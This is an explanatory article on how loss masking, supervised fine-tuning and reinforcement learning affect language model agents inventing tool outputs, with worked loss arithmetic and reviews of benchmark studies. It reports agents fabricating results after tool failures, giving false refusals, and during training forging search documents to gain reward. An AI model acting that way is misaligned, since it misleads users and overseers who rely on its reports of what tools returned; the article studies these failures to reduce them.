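# How training affects whether language model agents invent tool outputs

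## Agent transcripts, training losses and what counts as an invented tool result

A language model agent is a language model connected to software that carries out its requests, such as searching the web, querying a database, running code or reading a file. Each run produces a transcript containing the model's writing and the tools' output. Developers train new models on these transcripts, often tens of thousands at a time, and the resulting models sometimes report tool results that no tool produced. Researchers disagree about whether the training encourages these invented results and which changes to the training would stop them.

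### The Oslo transcript

Suppose a user asks for the current weather in Oslo. The model's context includes a description of a tool called get_weather, which takes a place name. The model writes a request with the tool's name and the argument "Oslo", then stops generating. A program outside the model reads the request, runs the lookup and adds the result, "4°C, light rain", to the transcript. The model then answers that it is 4°C in Oslo with light rain.

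The user wrote the question, the model wrote the request and the answer, and the weather service produced "4°C, light rain". The outside program is the harness, and the text it inserts for a tool is an observation. Researchers call the text the model writes, including any reasoning, "action tokens", and they call the whole record, in order, a "trajectory".

Developers' manuals agree on this division of labour. Hugging Face's *Tool use* states that "a model cannot actually call the tool itself." In OpenAI's *Function calling*, the developer's application runs the call and sends the output back in a second request. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that a few tools, such as web search, run on the company's own servers. The developer doesn't handle those results, but the model still doesn't write them.

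A model processes text as tokens, which are chunks that average three or four characters in English according to Qwen's *Key Concepts*, the guide to Alibaba's Qwen models. A conversation with several speakers reaches the model as one long sequence of tokens, with special control tokens marking where each speaker's turn begins and ends. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* makes the same point about chat models in general. Qwen's format even puts a tool result inside a user turn, wrapped in a pair of tags. So "4°C, light rain" counts as an observation because it came from a tool. Nothing in the characters proves where they came from, and a model that can write arbitrary text can write the same ones, tags included, unless something stops it.

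Two things can stop generation after a tool request. One is the end-of-turn token, a control token that closes each turn in the training data. The model learns to produce it after a request, and the generating software halts when it appears. The other is a stop sequence, a string that the harness uses as a signal to halt generation. Anthropic's *Legacy tool use*, which documents a format the company has since replaced, told developers to use the tag closing the tool request as a stop sequence, so that generation would pause until the real result was available. If neither works, generation continues past the request, and the model writes the text that follows, even if it looks like a tool result.

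### What training changes

A language model generates text one token at a time. At each position it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given everything before that position, and the software picks one. Training on existing text uses the same probabilities. The loss at a position is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next:

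$$\ell_i = -\log p(y_i \mid y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. The cross-entropy loss is the average of these losses over all counted positions, and training adjusts the model's weights to lower it.

A loss mask is a list of ones and zeros that determines which tokens count toward the average loss. In observation masking, a developer gives the tokens of "4°C, light rain" a zero but leaves them in the context, so the model still reads them before it learns to write the answer. Observation supervision gives those tokens a one, which trains the model to assign high probability to "4°C, light rain" after seeing the request for Oslo. The choice can affect a large share of the data. In *Don't Mask the Environment*, Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026) trained on 50,000 command-line trajectories in which observations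 made up about 45% of the tokens.

Training on transcripts in this way is called supervised fine-tuning, or SFT. Developers collect good runs, usually from a stronger model, and train the new model to reproduce the tokens counted in the loss. If the collection contains only weather lookups that worked, the model gets no example of what to write when a lookup fails.

In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts at a task. A checker scores each attempt, for example by running tests on the code the agent wrote, and training makes the tokens of high-scoring attempts more likely. GRPO, the most common variant in this literature, scores several attempts at the same task relative to one another. A checker that scores only the final answer gives a lucky guess about Oslo the same reward as a real lookup.

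Preference training uses pairs of responses to the same context, one marked better, and shifts the model towards the better one. Direct preference optimization (DPO) does this without first training a separate scoring model. In *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's handbook on reinforcement learning, Verma (2026) gives a simplified but useful summary of the three methods: fine-tuning teaches form, preference tuning teaches taste, and reinforcement learning against a checkable reward teaches judgment.

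### Predicting, forging and claiming a result

Arguments about invented results often run together three different things, and the Oslo transcript separates them fairly cleanly.

A model can predict a tool result without generating it. If a transcript stops just after the weather request, the model assigns some probability to "4°C, light rain" as the next stretch of text. A model trained on many weather lookups will favor text in the usual format and give 4°C a higher probability than 40°C. Anyone can measure this by running the model on the real transcript and computing the loss on the tool result. The model writes nothing during this measurement, so no user can be misled. Zhang and colleagues, who deliberately train on observations, rely on this separation between predicting and generating. Their agents learn to predict tool output but never generate it in use, because the harness always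 supplies the real output.

Now suppose the model keeps writing after its request. It produces a block in the format of a tool result, "7°C, sunny", and answers the user from it, although the weather service never ran. This is a forged observation, meaning text in the place or format of a tool result that no tool produced. It is especially awkward to deal with because the model treats the block as evidence in everything it writes afterwards, and a person skimming the transcript may do the same.

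Text that a model writes in place of a tool's output need not be wrong, though. *Tool-to-Self* (2026) trains a model to generate the observations of visual tools itself, so that it can later work without the tools. These tools perform computations on an image the model already has, so the model can in principle recover the result, and nobody running the system believes that a tool ran. By contrast, the current temperature in Oslo is nowhere in the context, so a model can write a plausible value but has no way to recover the actual reading.

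The remaining case is an unsupported result claim, where the model invents the result in its answer. For example, the harness runs the lookup, the weather service returns a garbled value, and the model tells the user that it is 7°C and sunny. The observation in the transcript is real rather than forged, but it can't support the answer. A run can contain both faults, since an answer copied from a forged block is also a claim about a result that no tool returned.

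*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that forces a tool call, injects an unusable result, and sorts the responses into four groups. Suppose an assistant looks up the weather in Oslo and the weather service returns an unreadable value. An honest report would state that. An unfaithful refusal would falsely claim that the assistant isn't permitted to look up weather, even though it has a tool for doing so. A hedged response would give a value with a warning, and a fabrication would give one without a warning. Under a prompt resembling those in deployed products, Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older Google model, fabricated in 13.95% of 688 cases. Adding unfaithful refusals brought the total that the paper classes as dishonest to 14.10%.

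Almost all of that depended on whether the tool reported its failure. The dishonesty rate was 0.0% when the result carried an explicit error status and 45.3% when the status read "ok" but the value had been blacked out. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) found a similar pattern over 2,100 runs with injected faults. Between 6% and 26% of runs ended in a confident fabrication, depending on the model, but when permission was explicitly denied, agents honestly reported the failure 78.1% of the time. In one run, the agent reported total revenue of $32,000 "across all rows" when the true total was $48,750, because the read had returned half the rows.

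These rates may include more than invention, because Sethi and colleagues also count it as fabrication when the model repeats the garbled string as though it were the answer. That misleads the user, but the tool did return the string. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026) instead distinguishes "false success" (saying that a failed action worked) from "fabricated detail" (specifics that would require evidence the model never received). More importantly for the question of training, Sethi and colleagues tested finished models through an interface and did no training themselves, so their results show that the behaviour exists and when it appears, but not where it comes from.

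The harness can be part of that origin. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) examined 13 models in a text-based harness that set no stop sequence and accepted a request and a final answer in the same output. Depending on the model, between 0% and 42.5% of runs reported a tool's result or action although the model had received no tool output. Gurram could trace the cause for the proprietary models. In 462 of their 469 runs without a tool call, the model wrote the request and the final answer together, so the harness ended the episode before running anything. In the Oslo case, the model would request the weather and report it in the same output. The open model Qwen2.5-14B issued tool calls in 61% of runs under this harness and in 93.5% under an interface built for function calling. A comparison of two training methods is therefore of little use unless both models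 run in the same harness.

### Two meanings of "tool hallucination"

In most papers, "tool hallucination" means something other than inventing a tool's output. *Reducing Tool Hallucination via Reliability Alignment* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses it for four kinds of bad tool call: calling an irrelevant or nonexistent tool, repeating a call pointlessly, formatting a call wrongly, and making up the parameters. Its hallucination rate for a task is the number of such calls divided by the total number of calls.

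In the Oslo example, if the model calls a nonexistent tool named get_oslo_weather, receives an error and tells the user that the lookup failed, its hallucination rate is 100%, even though it has invented no result. If the model instead calls nothing and announces 7°C and sun, it gets a perfect score of zero, because Xu and colleagues set the rate to zero when a task has no calls. The rate is also zero if the model makes a correct call and then ignores the result in its answer. Their second measure subtracts from the success rate the tasks in which a hallucinated call contaminated the outcome. It also counts only tasks with a bad call, so it would miss both of the runs that scored zero.

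So a training method can cut the reported rate of tool hallucination without reducing invented results. It could even increase them if the model learned to avoid risky calls by answering without calling a tool. That might not happen in practice, because a model that calls tools properly has fewer occasions to invent results, but we can't tell from this measure.

Other papers also apply "hallucination" to faulty tool calls. In *StateMirror* (2026), 43.9% of 4,398 coding trajectories contain at least one hallucinated tool call, which does not mean forged output. The tool-use category in *AgentHallu* (2026) covers missing calls, unnecessary calls and wrong arguments. The survey by Lin, Ning and colleagues (2025), *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations*, defines agent hallucination more broadly, as fictitious or erroneous operations anywhere from reasoning to communication, which covers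 both bad calls and invented results.

Task success is no better as a proxy for fabrication. Sethi and colleagues point out that ordinary benchmarks give an invented wrong answer and a truthful report of failure the same score. Gurram found that a crude score can even count fabricated answers as successes. Under text matching, Gemini 2.0 Flash appeared to solve 63.4% of 306 tasks because its answers mentioned the right city or event. Under a validator that checked the executed calls and the values they returned, it solved 5.6%, and 51.0% of its runs were fabricated.

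### The question and four answers to it

Training on transcripts that mix the model's text with tool output might teach the model to write the tool output itself. *Davinci-Tool* (2026) leaves tool output out of the loss across 30,395 demonstrations, so the model reads results without being trained to write them. Zhang and colleagues instead argue for training on tool output, because a model that has learned to predict what its actions will do is a better starting point for reinforcement learning. Another proposal is to include failed calls in the training data, each followed by an honest report, so that the model has examples to imitate when a tool fails. Xu and colleagues use preference training against tool hallucination, rewarding the model for asking the user or changing tools when it can't make a sound call.

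## The case for leaving tool output out of supervised fine-tuning

Most teams that fine-tune agents on transcripts exclude tool output from the loss. Verma argues that training a model to predict search results, page HTML or API responses teaches it to "hallucinate the environment", so that it writes what a tool would plausibly return instead of calling the tool and reading the result. A web agent that did this would invent page contents, field values and confirmation screens.

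Supervised fine-tuning makes each token counted in the loss more likely in the context where it appeared, and a tool result always comes straight after a request. An unmasked transcript of the Oslo lookup trains the model to follow a weather request with a weather report, because the loss doesn't distinguish the model's text from the tool's. Training on tool output also seems to have little benefit, because the harness supplies the real result in every run and the model never needs to write one. The main reason to doubt the conclusion is that the end-of-turn token should stop generation before the model can write a result.

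Verma adds that the training dashboard would not reveal the damage, because the loss keeps falling smoothly while the model gets worse. Verma recommends letting the model write freely and reading what it writes. Arithmetic on the Oslo transcript shows why the loss curve is a poor guide.

### The masked loss, worked through

The masked loss is the average loss over the tokens whose mask value $m_i$ is one:

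$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{\sum_i m_i \log p(y_i \mid y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})}{\sum_i m_i}$$

*TriPhysBench* (2026), which trains an agent to solve physics problems, and *Davinci-Tool* both leave tool output out of the loss by setting its mask to zero. *TriPhysBench* averages the loss over the assistant's tokens in each trajectory and then averages over trajectories, so a long trajectory counts no more than a short one. *Davinci-Tool* adds up the losses on the assistant's tokens without dividing, which gives longer trajectories more weight.

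Tools do not run during supervised fine-tuning. *Thinking with Programming Vision* (2025), which teaches models to work on images by writing code, saves tool results while building the dataset and feeds them to the model during training.

Suppose we cut the Oslo transcript to ten tokens and invent a probability for each:

| Token | Written by | Probability | Loss | Mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| get_weather | model | 0.80 | 0.223 | 1 |
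| Oslo | model | 0.95 | 0.051 | 1 |
| end of turn | model | 0.90 | 0.105 | 1 |
| 4 | weather service | 0.05 | 2.996 | 0 |
| °C | weather service | 0.90 | 0.105 | 0 |
| light | weather service | 0.10 | 2.303 | 0 |
| rain | weather service | 0.60 | 0.511 | 0 |
| 4 | model | 0.85 | 0.163 | 1 |
| °C | model | 0.98 | 0.020 | 1 |
| end of turn | model | 0.90 | 0.105 | 1 |

The model's six tokens have a total loss of 0.668, so the masked loss is 0.668 / 6, or 0.111. Without the mask, the total loss over all ten tokens is 6.582, so the average is 0.658. The four tokens from the weather service make up 90% of that total.

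A token's loss only roughly measures its influence on the weights. With cross-entropy, the gradient on the raw score of the correct token has size $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave that token, so a token the model already expects contributes little to the update. Summing $1 - p$ gives 2.35 for the weather service's tokens and 0.62 for the model's own. By this measure, nearly four-fifths of an unmasked update would go toward predicting the weather service's output.

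If unmasked training then raises the probability of the first "4" from 0.05 to 0.5, the average loss drops by about a third, from 0.658 to 0.428. A developer watching the loss curve would think the agent was improving, although the probability of every token in the request and the answer is unchanged.

The gradient of the masked loss shows what the zeros do:

$$\nabla \mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{\sum_i m_i} \sum_i m_i \, \nabla \log p(y_i \mid y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

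Setting a token's loss weight to zero removes its term from the loss, so the model isn't trained directly to write "4°C, light rain" after its request. The tool output still affects training through the tokens that follow it. When the model predicts the "4" in its answer, it attends to the "4" from the weather service, and the gradient from the answer updates the weights involved, so the model still learns to use tool output.

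Hiding the observation from the model altogether would be a serious mistake. The model would then train on the answer "4°C" without seeing a reading, which is an example of inventing a result. *TriPhysBench* warns that the loss mask serves a different purpose from the attention mask, which controls what the model can read.

*ACC* (2026) objects that masking leaves a "supervision blind spot". Observation tokens get a gradient only indirectly, through later tokens that count toward the loss, so the paper claims that the model never learns to combine evidence scattered over several turns. That claim is too strong, because the paper's own equation includes a term for the final answer, which the model predicts with every earlier result in its context. But a run with twenty tool calls has only one final answer, so the signal for combining evidence may well be weak.

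Masking the loss on tool output avoids training the model to write it, but doesn't make the model less likely to write it. A model pretrained on server logs and terminal sessions could already write convincing tool output before fine-tuning, and masked fine-tuning contains no examples that teach it not to.

### When tool output is long

Tool output distorts the loss more when it is longer than the four tokens in the weather example. Suppose the service returns a detailed forecast of 2,000 tokens, with an average loss of 0.5, and the model's request and answer total 60 tokens, with an average loss of 0.11. The unmasked loss is then 0.489, and the forecast accounts for more than 99% of it. If the average loss on the model's own tokens doubled to 0.22, the unmasked loss would rise only to 0.492.

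Each of the model's tokens also loses weight in the average, from 1/60 to 1/2,060. The share of environment tokens in real data varies widely. Verma describes agent data as mostly environment tokens and uses 90% as an illustration, while the share was about 45% in Zhang and colleagues' command-line data. The dominance of tool output is a reason to give it a smaller weight, such as 0.1 or 0.01, but the case for a weight of zero also depends on Verma's claim that learning to predict tool output does harm.

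### How the mask became standard

The early papers on agent fine-tuning don't make that claim. Chen, Shu and colleagues (2023), in *FireAct*, trained models on 500 successful runs in which GPT-4 answered questions with a Google search tool. They treated masking as a side experiment, in an appendix on "world modelling", and their main models appear to have trained on the search results. The headline scores for the 7- and 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 models, 26.2 and 34.4, are identical to the unmasked scores in that appendix. (The appendix labels the models CodeLlama in one place and Llama 2 in another, but the scores fit Llama 2.)

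In *AgentTuning*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Llama 2 chat models on a mixture of 1,866 agent runs and ordinary conversations, and computed the loss only on the model's output. Their format had two roles, user and model, so whatever the environment returned was labelled as user text and excluded from the loss. They explain the chat format as a convenient way to mix data from different sources, but give no reason for the masking, which seems to be a habit carried over from training chatbots.

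Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) mention the loss mask in passing in *Agent-FLAN*, without reference to tool output. They rewrote agent runs as conversations, inserting prompts that ask for each part of a tool call, and noted that these prompts cause little overfitting because the loss covers only the assistant's side.

*Agent-FLAN* discusses hallucination at length, but in a different sense. Its benchmark, Agent-H, counts how often a model writes in a tool-calling format when the right response is a plain reply. Adding "negative samples" to the training data cut one of the benchmark's two error rates from 15.6% to 9.9% and the other from 13.5% to 11.9%. In some of these samples, the user asks for live data, such as a cryptocurrency's price history, when no tools are available, and the assistant says it has no access to real-time data. Training on these samples comes closer to training against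 invented results than the mask does, but Agent-H doesn't count invented results.

Later papers do give reasons for masking tool output, and two of those reasons concern memorisation. *AgentMath* (2025) masks the output of a code interpreter so that the model won't memorise it. In *Structured Agent Distillation for Large Language Model Agents*, Liu, Kong and colleagues (2026) want to avoid overfitting to fixed text that reflects the environment rather than the agent's behaviour.

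*FaithEyes* (2026) gives the argument closest to Verma's. It masks tool output because the model's task is to write code and answer questions, not to guess what the environment will return, and it calls this masking essential for a stable start before reinforcement learning. It also masks some of the model's own text. Some training examples contain a deliberately wrong first call followed by a correct one, and *FaithEyes* masks the wrong call so that the model can read the mistake without learning to make it.

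By 2026, *ACC* described masking all tool responses as standard, and training libraries have it built in. For example, the *nemo_automodel.components.datasets.llm.agent_chat* module in NVIDIA's NeMo AutoModel library prepares agent transcripts and leaves user and tool tokens out of the loss. By default, the loss includes every assistant turn and its reasoning, but developers can exclude the reasoning or include only the last turn.

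### How masks go wrong

A mask depends on software correctly identifying who wrote each token, and that software fails in ways that are easy to miss. Verma documents a case with Qwen3.5 and TRL, Hugging Face's fine-tuning library. TRL can restrict the loss to the assistant's turns, which it finds by looking for markers in the model's chat template. Qwen3.5's template lacks those markers, so TRL either stops with an error or returns a mask of all zeros, depending on the version.

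An all-zero mask turns the formula above into zero divided by zero, and what a developer sees depends on how the software handles that. According to Verma, the run can proceed with a plausible loss curve while the model learns nothing. Switching the option off removes the error but puts tool results and user messages back into the loss. Contributors offered to add the markers to the template, but the Qwen team declined because it considers masking the training framework's job, so each developer has to patch the template.

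Wrong labels cause a similar problem. NVIDIA's library accepts two common dataset formats, one that labels tool output "tool_response" and one that labels it "observation", and it has to translate both before building the mask. If a dataset stores an entire run as one block of assistant text, with the tool results inside it, a mask based on roles includes those results in the loss, even though the developer believes they are masked.

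A mask that is off by one token can matter as much. A language model's output at one position is its prediction for the next position, so the code has to shift the mask to match. If it doesn't, the loss for the ten-token transcript includes the prediction of the weather service's "4", because the end-of-turn token just before it has a one. The loss leaves out the predictions of "get_weather" and of the "4" in the answer, because the tokens just before them have zeros. The model is then trained to begin the weather service's output, but not to choose a tool or produce the first token of its report. The loss is 0.656, almost the same as with no mask.

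Verma recommends checking that the mask is the same length as the transcript, that it contains some ones, and that it is zero for every tool result, and then reading one example with the mask laid over it. These checks would catch the Qwen3.5 bug and the labelling errors, but not the shift error, because in that case the mask is correct and the loss applies it incorrectly.

The end-of-turn token is also easy to leave out by mistake. The patch for Qwen3.5 wraps the assistant's text in a pair of markers, and if the closing marker comes before the end-of-turn token, that token falls outside the mask. The model is then trained to write tool requests but not to stop after them, so it may go on to invent the tool's output.

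*Agentic On-Policy Distillation Implicitly Reshapes LLMs' ReAct Patterns* (2026) found that masking only the tags around a tool call led to far more malformed calls than masking the whole call. The setting differs slightly from supervised fine-tuning because a student model writes its own attempts and a teacher model gives feedback on each token. When the researchers removed the loss from only the tags, 4,424 of the student's 15,441 calls on a customer-service benchmark (29%) contained invalid JSON. When they removed it from both the tags and the contents, 33 of 11,905 calls (0.3%) did.

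In another run, the same researchers dropped the feedback that made tokens less likely and kept the feedback that made them more likely. Of the 8,573 well-formed calls that resulted, 7,531 named a tool that didn't exist. These are bad calls, not invented results, but they show that removing tokens or feedback from a loss can change behaviour in unexpected ways.

Long tool output can also push a transcript past the maximum length that developers often set. NVIDIA's documentation warns that ordinary truncation usually removes the final assistant answer. In the Oslo case, the model would then train on asking for the weather but never on reporting it. The library can instead drop the oldest exchanges and keep the last one, but developers have to turn this option on.

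### What comparisons of masked and unmasked training measured

Verma gives an argument for this warning, but the chapters containing it don't report how often agents invent tool outputs after either kind of training. Three studies that compared different losses on agent transcripts measured how well the agent did its task and did not count invented outputs.

The *FireAct* appendix is the cleanest of the three. It reports the percentage of exactly correct answers on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts:

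| Training runs | 7B, masked | 7B, unmasked | 13B, masked | 13B, unmasked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search only | 26.0 | 26.2 | 34.6 | 34.4 |
| Search, plus reasoning without search | 24.0 | 22.2 | 24.8 | 30.2 |
| Search, plus self-reflection | 25.2 | 24.8 | 30.6 | 30.6 |
| All three | 26.0 | 24.8 | 27.2 | 31.0 |

The mask raises the smaller model's score by 0.8 points on average and lowers the larger one's by 2.3. With 500 test questions, each score has a standard error of about two points, so most of these gaps mean little. The widest gap, 5.4 points, appeared when the researchers added runs that contain no search results, so it looks more like noise than an effect of masking those results. Chen, Shu and colleagues conclude that learning to predict observations has no consistent effect on performance. That is some evidence against the worry about memorisation, since these models trained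 on the same few hundred runs 30 times.

A 2024 blog post, *Impact of prompt masking on LLM agent planning performance*, compared two fine-tuned versions of a planner, a model that describes the next step and picks a tool for it. The unmasked version trained on everything in the transcript, and the masked version trained only on its own completions. The author had hoped that the unmasked planner would learn from earlier pairs of tasks and observations. Over 12 evaluation runs, the unmasked planner passed 88% of the time, the masked planner 85%, and GPT-4 90%. The difference between the two fine-tuned planners had a p-value of 0.10, and the author tentatively concluded that masking made no significant difference.

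That result is weak evidence either way. Twelve runs could easily miss a real gap of three points, and the mask covered the whole prompt, including the instructions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of masking tool output. Unfortunately, the author didn't count invented results, even though the simulated tools sometimes returned incomplete observations or none at all, which is when an agent might invent one.

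Liu and colleagues report the largest difference, and it favours selective training. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, a small model succeeded 56.3% of the time when trained with separate losses for its reasoning and its actions, and 48.2% with a single loss over the whole sequence. But the single loss also removes the separate treatment of reasoning and actions, the paper's main idea, so the eight-point difference can't be attributed entirely to masking the tool output.

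Better task scores wouldn't show whether an agent invents tool outputs. In a separate test, Chen, Shu and colleagues made the search tool return "None" half the time. The fine-tuned GPT-3.5's score fell from 39.2% to 33.6%, while the same model with prompting alone fell much further, from 31.4% to 20.8%. They interpret the smaller drop as robustness, and they may be right. But an agent that received "None", made up a search result and happened to give the right answer would also have scored a point.

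## The case for leaving tool output out of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning raises or lowers the probability of tokens according to the reward. This is a sensible way to adjust the model's choices, but the model didn't choose the tool's tokens. That is a reason to mask them whether or not learning to predict tool output does harm.

The mathematics makes this precise. Researchers call the model in training the policy and write it $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for its weights. The probability of a whole trajectory $\tau$ is a product with one factor per token. The policy determines the factors for the tokens it wrote, and the tool determines the rest:

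$$p_\theta(\tau) = \prod_{t \in \text{model}} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}) \prod_{t \in \text{tool}} P(y_t \mid y_{<t})$$

Training tries to raise the expected reward $R$. The gradient of that expectation involves the logarithm of $p_\theta(\tau)$, which turns the product into a sum. The tool's terms then drop out, because changing the model's weights doesn't change what a search engine returns for a given query:

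$$\nabla_\theta \, \mathbb{E}[R] = \mathbb{E}\Big[ R \sum_t I(y_t) \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}) \Big]$$

The indicator $I(y_t)$ is the loss mask again, equal to one for the model's tokens and zero for the tool's. The mask is a design choice in supervised fine-tuning, but here it follows from the derivation. Without it, the formula does not give the gradient of the expected reward. More data won't generally fix the error, because successful and failed attempts tend to retrieve different text.

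This rules out weighting the loss on tool output by the reward, but not adding a separate loss that trains the model to predict tool output regardless of the reward.

### A rewarded search, step by step

Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Search-R1*, trained models to answer questions with a Wikipedia search tool. They put the mask into GRPO and into PPO, an older method that uses a second trained model to estimate how well an attempt should go. For a single attempt, both methods maximise

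$$\mathcal{J} = \frac{1}{\sum_t I(y_t)} \sum_t I(y_t) \, \min\big( r_t A_t, \; \text{clip}(r_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon) \, A_t \big), \qquad r_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid y_{<t})}$$

The advantage $A_t$ measures how much better or worse the attempt went than expected. The importance ratio $r_t$ compares the token's probability now with its probability when the model made the attempt. Clipping removes the incentive to push that ratio above $1 + \epsilon$ when the advantage is positive, or below $1 - \epsilon$ when it is negative ($\epsilon$ is 0.2 in these experiments). GRPO also penalises drifting from the starting model, and Jin and colleagues mask retrieved tokens in that penalty too.

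One of their test questions asks where the singer behind the women's fragrance Curious was born. In a shortened version of a successful attempt, the model searches for the fragrance and receives a passage naming Britney Spears. It then searches for her birthplace, receives a passage that mentions McComb, Mississippi, and gives that as its answer.

With GRPO, Jin and colleagues sample five attempts per question. If only one is correct, the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0. GRPO subtracts the mean, 0.2, from each reward and divides the result by the standard deviation, 0.4. The correct attempt gets an advantage of 2, and each of the others gets −0.5.

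The mask limits the advantage of 2 to the model's reasoning, its two queries and its answer. Without the mask, the advantage would also apply to both passages and the tags that the harness puts around them. The update would make the model more likely to follow a search for Spears's birthplace with an opening results tag and a passage about McComb. If the model generated that text itself, the text would be a forged observation.

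Suppose the four failed attempts also retrieved the fragrance passage, but guessed a city without searching again. The advantages on that passage are 2 and four times −0.5, which add up to zero, so their effects on its probability roughly cancel. The birthplace passage appears only in the successful attempt, so its advantage is still 2. Unmasked training would therefore favour the passages that contain answers, which are the ones a model gains most from inventing. If a failed attempt had retrieved the birthplace passage and misread it, training on that attempt would push down the probability of an accurate passage.

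As in supervised fine-tuning, improbable tokens get the largest pushes, but the advantage now multiplies them, so the size of a push at the first step is $|A|(1-p)$. In the successful attempt, a token that the model sampled at a probability of 0.8 gets a push of 0.4. If the model gave "McComb" in the retrieved passage a probability of 0.01, that token gets a push of 1.98. The model mostly samples tokens to which it assigns high probability, but a search engine can return text that is improbable under the model. *Selective Rollout* (2026), which trains agents with a simplified GRPO loss, gives a practical reason for the mask: without it, the size of the gradient spikes when the environment returns unexpected text.

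### What the ablations measured

Jin and colleagues tested the mask by training the same models without it. They trained the 3- and 7-billion-parameter base versions of Qwen2.5 with PPO on questions from Natural Questions (NQ) and HotpotQA. The reward was one for an answer that exactly matched the reference and zero otherwise.

Sun, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *ZEROSEARCH*, ran a similar comparison on Llama-3.2-3B, but replaced the search engine during training with a second language model that writes plausible search results. They fine-tuned this simulator on real pairs of queries and documents, and its prompt includes the correct answer to the question. At test time the agent used Google. The table gives the percentage of exact matches in both studies:

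| Test set | Qwen2.5-7B, masked | Qwen2.5-7B, unmasked | Qwen2.5-3B, masked | Qwen2.5-3B, unmasked | Llama-3.2-3B, masked | Llama-3.2-3B, unmasked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 48.0 | 38.8 | 40.6 | 34.6 | 43.4 | 41.6 |
| TriviaQA | 63.8 | 56.7 | 58.7 | 48.4 | 63.8 | 61.0 |
| PopQA | 45.7 | 39.1 | 43.5 | 36.5 | 48.4 | 46.6 |
| HotpotQA | 43.3 | 32.5 | 28.4 | 24.1 | 32.2 | 29.8 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 38.2 | 32.1 | 27.3 | 24.4 | 35.6 | 33.6 |
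| MuSiQue | 19.6 | 10.8 | 4.9 | 5.3 | 13.8 | 13.8 |
| Bamboogle | 43.2 | 30.4 | 8.8 | 10.4 | 15.28 | 15.28 |
| Average | 43.1 | 34.3 | 30.3 | 26.2 | 36.07 | 34.53 |

The mask raised the average score by 8.8 points on the larger Qwen model, 4.1 on the smaller one and 1.5 on Llama. Jin and colleagues call the masked models consistently better, which is slightly too strong, since the smaller Qwen model scores higher without the mask on MuSiQue and Bamboogle. Those two gaps are tiny, though, and that model answers few of these questions correctly with or without the mask.

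Each number appears to come from a single training run, and reinforcement learning runs vary a lot. With the mask on, switching the 7B model from PPO to GRPO lowered its average from 43.1 to 35.0, almost as much as removing the mask did. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, the simulator returns more unhelpful documents as training goes on. Fixing the share of unhelpful documents at one half lowered the Llama model's score by 1.2 points, close to the 1.5-point drop from removing the mask. The Qwen results are decent evidence that the mask improves accuracy. The Llama result also suggests this but wouldn't be convincing alone.

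It's not clear why the gap is so much smaller for Llama. The simulator's documents are short, about 30 words each, so they contribute less to the loss. Text written by one language model may also be easier for another to predict than Wikipedia is, which would make the gradients from that text smaller. But the studies also used different models and training algorithms, and neither tested these explanations.

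*Tool-Star* (2025) reports the most severe failure, in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct trained to use several tools, including search and a Python interpreter. Without the mask, the reward quickly collapsed to −1. The paper contrasts this with earlier findings for a single tool and suggests that feedback from several tools makes training less stable. The Qwen models trained with only a search tool did not collapse without the mask. The 7B model still scored 34.3, compared with 27.6 for the same model trained by reinforcement learning without search.

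These comparisons measure reward during training, and the two studies in the table also measure exact-match accuracy afterwards, but none of them counts forged observations. The lower scores probably don't come from forging after a search, because Jin and colleagues' harness stops generation at the closing search tag and inserts real passages. An unmasked model could have learned to write convincing passages, but it would rarely have had the chance to do so. Noisy updates are a simpler explanation for the lost accuracy.

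The harness doesn't stop a model from writing a results block without searching first. If the model then guessed the right answer, it would get the full reward in training and a point in the evaluation. A direct test would be to switch off the stop at the search tag, run the masked and unmasked models, and count the results blocks each one writes.

### Documents the model wrote itself

Song, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *R1-Searcher*, saw the model forge search results during training, even though their method masks retrieved documents and pauses generation after each query. The model sometimes skipped the query and wrote its own "external documents", including the tags that normally surround search results. The researchers list this first among the problems that led them to tighten their reward, but don't report how often it happened before or after the change.

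A mask based on who wrote each token keeps real tool output out of the update, but it can't prevent an outcome reward from teaching the model to forge documents. The model writes the forged documents itself, so the mask value $I(y_t)$ is 1 for their tokens, and a correct answer makes the whole forged block more likely next time.

Song and colleagues used the reward to discourage models from forging documents. In the first stage of training, an attempt earns 0.5 for searching at least once and 0.5 for correct format, and the format rules forbid writing documents without a search. A model that forges documents and never searches therefore earns nothing. In the second stage, the answer earns between 0 and 1 according to its word overlap with the reference, and a format violation subtracts 2. A perfect answer based on forged documents therefore scores −1, while a wrong answer in the correct format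 scores 0. This ordering is desirable, but the rule only catches documents that appear without a query.

They describe their mask as covering the document tags and the text between them, so software that implements this literally would also mask forged documents. The penalty could then make the surrounding tokens less likely but wouldn't act directly on the forged text or its opening tag. *T1* (2026), which trains agents to work in a terminal, avoids this by including a token in the loss exactly when the model sampled it, regardless of the surrounding tags.

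In *R-Search*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) deliberately train a model on some text that resembles tool output. The model searches, then copies the relevant passages into an evidence block before answering. They mask the retrieved documents but not the evidence, because the model wrote the evidence and can learn to select better passages. To score the evidence, they give it to a separate model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and check whether that model reaches the right answer.

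This follows the derivation correctly, but none of the rewards depends on whether the evidence matches the retrieved documents, even though the model is prompted for the original wording. A model that already suspected the answer could invent a supporting passage, attribute it to the search results and still earn the evidence reward. Zhao and colleagues don't measure whether this happens. When they removed the evidence, the 7B model's word-overlap score on HotpotQA fell from 64.4 to 61.9, but they also removed the evidence rewards, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of training on that text.

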